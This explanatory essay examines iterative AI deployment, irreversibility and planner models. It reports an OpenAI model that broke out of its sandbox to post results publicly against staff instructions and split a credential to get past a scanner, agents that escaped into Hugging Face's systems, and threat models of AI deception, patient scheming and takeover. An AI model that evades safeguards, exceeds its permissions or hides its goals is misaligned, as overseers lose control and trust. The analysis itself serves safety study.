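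OpenAI describes two incidents in detail. In one, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

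In the other incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole credential was never visible to the scanner. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

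OpenAI withdrew access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can stop them. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour (OpenAI gives no figures), and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, it had been allowing limited access again for several weeks and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

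This is the best of the four cases for a small first deployment, since a few employees found a serious problem before any customer had the model. It is less clear evidence that tests can't find such problems. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, and in the other incident the model was trying to extract solutions from an evaluation system. The standard tests were too short to give a persistent model time to misbehave, so longer ones might have caught the same behaviour. But someone would have had to think of running them, which OpenAI did only after the incidents.

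The GitHub incident is also unusual because it left public evidence that outsiders can check. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited the model's method. The leak did no apparent harm, but it shows that even a closely watched internal deployment can release something the developer can't take back.

The lessons also did not prevent OpenAI's next failure. That same month, agents running on an unreleased model escaped OpenAI's test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Mint reports that Altman told Fortune his reaction was that the company was "in a different league now".

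One of the four premises also doesn't apply to internal deployment, because schools, employers and governments can't adapt to a system that only OpenAI's staff have used. In 2023, the company argued for iterative deployment largely as a way to give society experience of AI, but in 2026 it used the term for a process in which the public learned of the problems from a blog post.

### Sutskever and Amodei

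Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. This plan would free the company from the pressure to ship products, but it would also mean giving up whatever the company could learn from releasing earlier systems.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He said his company might still build superintelligence directly, but would release it gradually even then. His main reason was that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine, so they have to see it before they respond properly. This argument supports OpenAI's premise about institutions more than its premise about tests. His change of mind carries some weight because his company had no product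 to defend, though he offered an argument rather than new evidence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come to favour more waiting. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development, with outside evaluators inside the companies and cooperation within the industry and between countries. He published a sequel on 30 November, reported in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

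Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His reasons are the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely.

He mainly proposes to slow the building of new models. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research into making later models more capable. In the meantime, the company can use the model for safety research and its staff have time to study it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期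 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So Anthropic would learn partly by waiting and partly from limited use.

Amodei wants a law that requires all leading developers to wait about 60 to 90 days and lets regulators extend the period. He would also require risk assessments when a company starts training a leading model, starts using it internally, or releases it. This requirement would have covered OpenAI's long-horizon model, which never reached the public.

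Anthropic's 14-day wait seems best suited to finding faults that experts can provoke on purpose. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery in only three days, but it had hundreds of millions of users. It took far longer to understand how people misused GPT-3, and Anthropic's researchers won't encounter spammers during the wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that the wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry. Amodei replies that it may get longer, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

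Critics find the wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would not be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei disagree partly about how quickly safety research produces answers, a rate that Acemoglu and Lensman called λ and could not measure either.

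Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic does. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in the documents for its stock market listing would carry legal risk.

According to Reuters, Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The overhang argument applies most directly to this pause, because if the company keeps improving models that the public can't use, the eventual release will be a larger step. The training delay has the opposite effect, since it slows the growth of the gap between the company's internal models and its public ones.

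### OpenAI's statements in November 2026

Altman repeated the case for iterative deployment at a conference in New York on 18 November. According to iFeng's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, he described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents as lessons in a learning process and called contact with reality the only known way to make the technology safe.

The Hugging Face break-in is an odd example to choose, however, because the agents were in a test and OpenAI had not released the model. The incident suggests that a capable system can come into contact with the outside world before anyone decides to deploy it, and that holding back a release therefore does not prevent every harm. That is a reason to improve containment during development, but it is little help in deciding whether to release the system sooner. At the same event, Altman called for "more caution, not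 less caution" and said it would be very bad if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to TheWrap.

On 30 November, he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and society could relax these limits as confidence in safety methods grows. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the standards to apply across the industry so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

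This proposal would largely answer Brundage's objection if developers adopted it, because they would have to demonstrate safety before continuing. Much would still depend on the measurements used. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Perplexity alone might not have given warning of the long-horizon model's problems, which came from its persistence.

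OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Iterative deployment depends on monitoring too. The company learned from its employees' use of the long-horizon model because it could read the model's reasoning and follow its actions. If a model could hide both, its developer would learn much less from deploying it, even if many people used it.

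## How deployment makes itself hard to reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. At first, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time they understand the effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could still correct after wide adoption.

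Gans's model contains both sides of the dilemma, because a larger first release reveals more about the technology but also locks in more use if adoption is irreversible. But Gans treats reversibility as fixed, whereas Collingridge argues that it declines as a technology is used more. With AI, the speed of this decline can vary widely. A developer that publishes a model immediately loses the power to withdraw it, while schools might take many years to lose the ability to teach without AI.

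### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, cut off customers, update the safeguards or shut the model down. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

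Developers also can't reliably repair a model after publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training. A company that hosts a model can fix a fault for every user at once. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, nobody can make the users of an open-weight model install a corrected version, and companies that build products on the model inherit its flaws.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial remedies. Investigators can try to trace a modified copy to the published model it came from, and developers can watermark the weights to make this easier. People can defeat both methods with some effort, and neither deletes a copy. Developers can also give the weights only to approved researchers instead of publishing them, though a single leak would end their control over who has the weights.

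Open weights have benefits, including private use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent audits. They also let outside researchers study the model more closely, but the developer can no longer see what most users do with it. Misuse may therefore be harder to detect, and if it is detected, nobody can withdraw the model.

### Work that reorganises around AI

Even when a developer can switch off a model, its customers may not be able to return to their old way of working. A company that has dismissed the people who used to do a task must find and train replacements before it can do the task without AI.

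Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models what happens to the dismissed workers. They join a queue for retraining, which can take only a limited number at a time. When the queue is long and wages in other jobs are low, some give up and leave the labour force for good. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and at its steepest point AI takes over routine tasks at a rate of

īκ/4 per year,

where ī is the share of these tasks that AI will eventually do and κ is the speed of adoption. Suppose that share is 40%. If adoption takes about 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, the peak rate is 2.5% of routine tasks a year. If it takes nine years, the peak rate is 5%. AI eventually replaces the same amount of work in both cases, but faster adoption makes more people leave permanently.

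Levy Yeyati assumes that these workers never return, so his model is not evidence that they wouldn't. He supports the assumption with research on American local labour markets that faced Chinese import competition, where job and wage losses lasted over a decade and many people left the labour force. If AI had similar effects, a government that banned a harmful system after several years could not restore those workers' careers.

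There is less evidence that people are losing skills. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international report, mentions initial findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and that users trust the tools' answers too readily. These findings are worrying, but they don't show whether people would recover the skill if they stopped using the tools. Reversing deployment would depend on that recovery, and on schools still having teachers who know how to work without AI.

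Some older technologies were much easier to reverse than others. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) notes that governments forced industry to replace leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons even though the alternatives cost more, whereas people knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones before many drivers switched. He also describes how light-water nuclear reactors became dominant, even though heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. The choice of light-water reactors for submarines drew private investment to that design, and other designs fell behind.

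Replacing a chatbot with a safer one might be like switching to unleaded petrol, since people could keep most of their routines. Giving up AI in an occupation that had reorganised around it would probably be more like replacing petrol cars, because people would have to change many other things at once.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Even replacing one chatbot with another can be difficult, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company needed only about a day to restore the previous version after an update made the model sycophantic, but removing the model altogether took much longer.

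OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Ordinary ChatGPT users got no transition period (Willison, 2025). After users protested, Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and on 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out 15 days later, on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

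Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that by February GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, including 451 as the default model. Its final removal came 190 days after the first attempt to remove it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 13% expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent a long time learning its quirks and had built their working routines around its answers. Others described it as a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

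According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company changed later models in response, and retired GPT-4o when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how attached users were, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users and does not say whether the total includes users who couldn't choose it. But it suggests that most people had switched to other models within six months.

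Wu also reports that OpenAI had presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. People who rely too much on a model will also resist its removal, so over-reliance is especially hard to correct if the developer discovers it late.

### Lobbying and competition

Governments may face stronger resistance than OpenAI did. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts Gans's view that people learn about AI mainly by using it, and that they learn faster as the industry grows. He adds that the industry gains political power as it grows. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may therefore be unable to act once it has that evidence.

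In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many voters it and its suppliers employ, where those voters live, how much money the industry has and how much the public likes it. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The example shows how fast a new industry can gain influence, but Callander does not estimate how fast AI companies are gaining it or how often they could block a regulator.

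Lobbying can also entrench a particular kind of AI. Callander expects the first companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies then have a reason to copy that technology, so that nobody can use the standards against them, leaving other approaches untried. That would add to the shortage of substitutes that Gans warned about.

Competition can also make deployment harder to reverse, because if one company's release leads rivals to launch similar systems, that company can withdraw only its own. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That August, OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2. This sequence is consistent with companies responding to one another's releases, but both might have released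 the same models anyway.

### Many small adoptions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden failure or AI takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. The second reason would disappear if AI could do the work better and more cheaply.

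Kulveit and colleagues base their economic argument on the fact that about 60% of US output is paid to workers, who can then buy what they want. If AI did most of the work, more of this income would go to the owners of AI, and companies would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted. Governments would also depend less on their citizens if they taxed AI companies instead of wages and replaced soldiers and officials with machines. They compare such governments to oil states that need little tax from their people.

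This outcome can arise without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps AI out of its army may fear falling behind. People could use one institution to correct another, but that can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their income to AI, it would gain power over people who had little left to bargain with.

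This harm would be particularly hard to learn about through deployment. Each employer might correctly judge that it could replace one department with AI and reverse the decision later, but after thousands of such decisions there might be too few trained people for every employer to do so. Output could keep growing in the meantime, so the usual economic statistics would look reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

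*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The objection has some force, because people would keep much of their bargaining power if AI remained poor at many kinds of work. Democracies also support many people who don't work, such as pensioners, though pensioners can vote and most have relatives who work. Kulveit and colleagues identify a way in which reversible steps could add up to an irreversible change, but they do not establish how likely that is.

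### How much irreversibility is acceptable

Acemoglu and Lensman used η for the chance that a sector gets stuck with the technology after a disaster, and a similar probability can describe cases between Gans's fully reversible and fully irreversible ones. Suppose first-period use is impossible to undo with probability η, and the planner finds this out only when trying to stop. The rest of the running example is unchanged, with a prior of 0.4 and a chance of detection equal to x, the share of the economy that adopts in the first period.

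If the planner can always withdraw and will adopt in full when no news arrives, then under Gans's formula the first period is worth −0.2x and the second −0.2 + 0.8x, before discounting.

The planner detects a harm with probability 0.4x and tries to stop. With probability η this fails, and the share x continues to lose 2 per unit of use, which adds an expected loss of 0.8ηx². The whole plan is therefore worth

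V(x) = −0.2x + 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.8x − 0.8ηx²) = −0.18 + 0.52x − 0.72ηx².

The slope of V is 0.52 − 1.44ηx. If η, the chance of getting stuck, is below 0.52/1.44, or about 0.36, the slope is positive up to x = 1, so full release is best. For higher η, the best release is x = 0.36/η, where the slope is zero, and the plan is worth −0.18 + 0.094/η. This value falls to zero when η is about 0.52. If η is any higher, the planner should not release the technology.

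| Chance that nobody can undo first-period use | Best first release | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.36 | 100% | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.01 |
| Above 0.52 | None | 0 |

These figures are new calculations from Gans's assumptions. Partial release is best only in a narrow range, and even there the release is large. Just below the upper limit, the planner should still release to 69% of the economy, because under Gans's detection rule a small release reveals too little to be worthwhile.

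The limits would be very different if a small release revealed most of what the planner needed to know. With the steeper detection curve from the pilot example (k = 20) and η at 0.5, the best first release is 16% of the economy, and the plan is worth 0.42 instead of 0.01, because irreversibility does much less damage when only a few people have to take the risk. A lower prior also helps. At 0.25, under Gans's original rule, full release is best until η reaches 0.78, and some release is worthwhile even if the planner is certain to get stuck.

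If Callander is right, η grows with the industry rather than staying fixed. Suppose it rises in proportion to the first release and reaches 0.5 at full scale. With a prior of 0.4 and Gans's detection rule, the best first release then covers 69% of the economy and is worth 0.06, while a full release would lose 0.02. The planner gains by leaving part of the economy out, partly because a smaller release is easier to withdraw.

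### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers do sometimes withdraw deployed models, and they can do it quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of its safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

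This is good evidence that a company can stop offering a new model when a government orders it to. But the conditions were favourable. Anthropic controlled access to the model, and customers had been using it for only three days. They could also return to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

The suspension of Fable 5 did not show whether people could stop using AI for a kind of work, because a software company that lost the model could have its programmers use another one the same afternoon. If the government had banned every AI system that writes code, companies would have had to hire more programmers or do less, and some of their existing staff might have had no experience of working without AI. Governments can end an established practice, as they did with leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, but both had workable substitutes.

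### What waiting can close off

Holding back does not necessarily keep every option open, because if cautious companies wait while others publish open-weight models, the public may end up depending on models that nobody can withdraw. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos, the more powerful class of model to which Fable 5 belongs. Chinese developers were also still publishing open-weight models that rivalled one of Anthropic's older systems.

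In the running example, a planner who faces an η of 0.6 should not release the technology, since the best available release is worth −0.02 and refusing is worth 0. But if there is a 50% chance that a rival will respond to a refusal by irreversibly releasing a similar system to everyone, the comparison changes. The rival's release is worth −0.38, so refusing is worth −0.19, and releasing first looks better.

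That conclusion holds only if the planner's release would keep the rival's system off the market. If the rival would go ahead anyway, the planner can't prevent the loss by going first. And if the planner's release encouraged rivals who would otherwise have waited, going first could make matters worse. A developer that says it must release a system because others will is therefore making a claim about how its rivals will react, and it should have evidence for it.

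Development may also continue in secret during a wait. If a ban covered only public release, companies could keep building and using AI internally, and outsiders would lose the evidence from public use and the chance to prepare. Unreleased systems could still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A wait keeps more options open if it also restricts development, or at least requires companies to tell a regulator what they are building.

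Some skills may decline even if no one deploys the technology. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Students who expect AI to do a job may choose not to train for it, and employers may stop teaching it to new staff, years before AI can do it well. A society that waits a long time could lose some of the human alternatives that waiting was supposed to protect.

### Keeping a way back

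Developers and governments can make deployment easier to reverse, as Collingridge recommended. In the running example, lowering η from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the value of the best plan from 0.01 to 0.20. Measures that achieve this are therefore worth up to 0.19 to a planner, nearly a fifth of the value a harmless technology would produce in one period of full use.

One such measure is a fallback system. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8. Companies could use a similar arrangement to keep working if a developer had to withdraw its newest model. This would not help with a harm that the older model also causes, such as people losing skills they no longer practice.

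For that kind of harm, the fallback has to be people who can work without AI. Employers could keep some staff who regularly do so, and schools could go on teaching and testing some subjects without it. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so companies facing competition may neglect it unless a regulator requires it. Governments can also expand retraining. In Levy Yeyati's model, better retraining makes the best speed of adoption faster, because fewer displaced workers give up.

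Expiry dates would help in a different way. A government could approve a use of AI for, say, three years, after which the permission would lapse unless the government renewed it. A regulator that discovered a harm could then let the permission lapse instead of having to overcome the industry's resistance to a ban, and the industry would have to win the argument for continuing. But an industry powerful enough to stop a ban may also be able to secure a renewal, and an expiry date has no effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

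Callander proposes two ways to address that political problem. The first is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes powerful, which would make it harder for legislators to intervene on the industry's behalf. He acknowledges that the industry might still capture the agency. The second is to keep the parts of the industry that have the most money separate from those that employ the most people, so that no single company has every source of political influence.

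Finally, a government could fund research on alternatives, so that people have something to switch to. Gans had suggested this for neglected AI architectures, but in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* he finds a case for funding the leading technology instead. Suppose each advance in that technology adds 2 units of output, and the technology does 3 units of damage. After one advance there is a net loss of 1, but after two there is a net benefit of 1, so more research might make the technology worth keeping. This works only if the damage grows more slowly than the output. If the second advance also doubled the damage to 6, the net loss would double to 2, and the government would still need an alternative.

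## Harms that experience reveals too late

Fallback systems, retraining and expiry dates help only if people can still use them after a harm appears. In Gans's reversible case they always can, because the planner stops after discovering a harm and loses nothing more. But some dangers could be revealed by the very disaster that people needed to prevent.

Suppose that a harmful technology in the running example reveals itself through a one-off loss of C, on top of its usual damage. At a prior of 0.4, full deployment with free withdrawal was worth 0.34. The extra loss has a probability of 0.4, so the plan is now worth

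0.34 − 0.4C.

With two periods, the planner should not deploy if C, the loss from finding out, exceeds 0.85, even though that is less than a harmless technology would produce in one period. If people could use the technology forever, the limit would be 13. A pilot offers little protection if a few users can trigger the same loss as the whole economy. With the steep detection curve (k = 20), a pilot raises the two-period limit only from 0.85 to about 1.2.

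The planner does better if a smaller, survivable problem serves as a warning first. Let w be the chance that a harmful technology produces a warning early enough to prevent the one-off loss. The plan is then worth 0.34 − 0.4(1 − w)C. To justify deployment, w must be at least 58% if C is 2, and at least 96% if C is 20. These are new calculations from Gans's assumptions, and nobody knows the right values for AI. The calculations do show why people who agree that developers can learn something from weak systems may still disagree about deploying stronger ones.

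### One chance to get it right

The best-known argument that AI can cause harms of this kind is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that at some level of capability, an AI whose goals conflict with human survival could kill everyone. He calls the first time developers run a system at that level the "first critical try". They can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't correct a bad enough mistake afterwards.

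Yudkowsky thinks people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they could keep retrying, and within six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He also sets a low bar for success, since he would accept a powerful AI that performed some decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he doesn't think developers can stay with weak systems, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can.

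In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted by the critic segyges in *Counting Arguments and AI*, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This is much stronger than the claim that developers have only one chance, because it also requires that they will almost certainly fail.

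In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in the early 1990s, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve over 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the physics very well, but it had never flown this particular probe to Mars before.

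The Viking 1 probe had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the probe could receive no more updates. Plans to correct AI after deployment face a similar risk, because the same failure can destroy both the system and the means of repairing it.

These examples show that careful preparation can fail, but not how often it does. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) cites the moon landing, a complex task that engineers got right on the first try after practising in similar conditions with lower stakes. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the French defences that Germany bypassed in 1940, but a commenter on his essay pointed out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked.

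### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn something beforehand about alignment, which means giving an AI goals that people would want it to have. He wrote that researchers can build small models of the expected failures and test their methods for understanding what happens inside a system.

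Christiano is less optimistic that developers will do this work. In most fields, people solve problems because their products won't work otherwise. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so experience won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

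Yudkowsky's 2026 essay accepts that earlier systems can teach us something and denies that he ever thought otherwise. He argues that the lessons have to come from experiments that don't kill everyone if they fail, and that this makes them different from the real case in the way that matters. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion, when even a person who never changes can tell which sum is worth stealing.

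Readers of the essay argued at length about whether Christiano had misrepresented Yudkowsky. The passage about gathering information supports Yudkowsky, but most of his later points in *AGI Ruin* are reasons why such information won't help much. Christiano therefore exaggerated Yudkowsky's position but didn't invent it.

Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism the readers had been discussing, gave the more useful reply under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that each level of capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AI can substantially change that probability. How much it changes depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Part of the benefit comes from using weaker AI to do safety research and strengthen the world's defences. Neither Yudkowsky's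 essay nor Marks's reply shows how large these effects are. Both men accept that w is above zero, but they disagree about whether it can get high enough.

### How an AI could reach a point of no return

Carlsmith separates several ideas that the phrase "first critical try" tends to combine. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a person killed by poisoned water couldn't learn from the mistake, but the drinker has good reason to think the water is safe. Irreversibility is alarming only when failure is also reasonably likely. Even then, people might learn enough from safer cases.

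He then asks when AI would first be able to take over, which he calls having a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What AI could do | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to any one system |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Harder to avoid, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
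| Short-term correlation | Many AIs could disempower people by seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs could do the same over a long time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about the unilateral kind. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having that advantage, for example by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. If they succeeded, one system's misbehaviour would be an ordinary accident they could learn from.

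The usual remedy is to use AI to guard computers against AI hackers and to supervise other AI. But if people need AI for this, the guards and the hackers may together be powerful enough to take over. Carlsmith doesn't think these AIs would automatically have a coordination advantage, because they may have no private way to communicate. He still expects some set of AIs to have such an advantage eventually if development and deployment continue unabated.

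A developer that releases systems gradually may have no single release at which to stop and check. Each release could add a few more agents to companies and armies, none dangerous alone, until people could no longer recover if many of them misbehaved around the same time. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening, and that getting through one may only lead to another with a more powerful system.

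### When trial and error stops working

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI alignment, people will probably survive, so safety researchers should concentrate on cases where it fails. This is sensible advice about where to look for disasters, but studying only the cases where the process fails doesn't show how likely failure is.

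Wentworth thinks the process could fail in two ways that Yudkowsky has described. Capability might jump so quickly that developers have to get the first very powerful system right, or an AI might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks other problems would cause failure more reliably.

According to Wentworth, developers can train a system to hide its problems. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some programmers fix errors, but others stop the software from reporting them. He thinks developers do something similar when they train an AI on people's ratings of its answers. Ratings can remove the faults that people notice, but they also favour systems whose remaining faults people overlook, even if those systems don't intend to deceive.

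GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI traced partly to users' ratings, supports the first half of this argument but not the conclusion that the problem would stay hidden until disaster. Users noticed the flattery while OpenAI could still restore the previous model.

Another failure comes from not knowing what to ask. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, the plans spread online, and only then does somebody discover that the design also makes an effective bomb. By then, the plans can't be withdrawn. Years of successful use would have shown that the generator produced electricity safely without revealing this danger.

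Another AI might warn people of such harms, but Wentworth doubts that they could always judge the warning. He compares them to a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder while one adviser tells him it will explode and another tells him it is for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, and testing the powder is dangerous. Christiano is more optimistic because he thinks that in nearly every field, checking a solution is much easier than producing one. That seems right for a mathematical proof or code that has to pass known tests, but it is less convincing for a product's effects over 20 years, where the only full check may be to wait.

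Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) presents a strategy for early AGI systems that assumes developers will make mistakes. Developers would prioritize building and testing safeguards that let them notice a misaligned model and change course, even if they hadn't solved alignment in general. If the safeguards worked, w would be higher. But each safeguard has to keep working when the system fails, unlike the repair mechanism on Viking 1.

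### When good behaviour is weak evidence

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are reassuring because a dangerous technology could cause one at any time. If it could do so only above some level of capability, years of safe use below that level would give people no information about what happens above it.

An AI willing to wait would make the threshold especially hard to see. Carlsmith notes that there may be no exact point at which an AI becomes able to take over, only a series of systems that are each more likely to succeed if they try. Suppose their chances of success are 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. A misaligned system that would try at 5% and one that would try only at 90% would have the same clean record before their first attempt. People would stop the first system 19 times in 20 and learn that the danger was real, but they would get a usable warning from the second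 only one time in ten.

The amount of warning depends partly on how patient a misaligned AI would be. *AGI Ruin* treats patience as likely, since an AI that understood its situation could see that it would do better to wait. But an AI might act early if it expected its developer to replace it soon with a successor that had different goals. Nobody has established which tendency would be stronger, and the answer could vary between systems.

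A system that behaves differently when watched causes a similar problem. Suppose a planner thinks a system has a 40% chance of being harmful, and that a harmful system has a 10% chance of revealing itself each month, independently of other months. Ten quiet months should lower the planner's probability of harm to 19%. A second planner also starts at 40%, but believes that one harmful system in ten gives itself away in the first month and the other nine always behave well while anyone is watching. The first quiet month lowers this planner's probability to 37.5%. The next nine don't change it, so the second planner should stop counting them as evidence, even though both planners see the same record and give a harmful system the same chance of being exposed in the first month.

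In partial reply, Christiano argues that training keeps selecting for systems that do impressive things, and so against systems that hide their abilities. Developers will therefore have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive before an AI can do something dangerous. This is a good reason to expect warning about what AI can do, but a weaker reason to expect warning about what it would choose to do, because a system can show all its skills while concealing its goals. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training to keep their influence.

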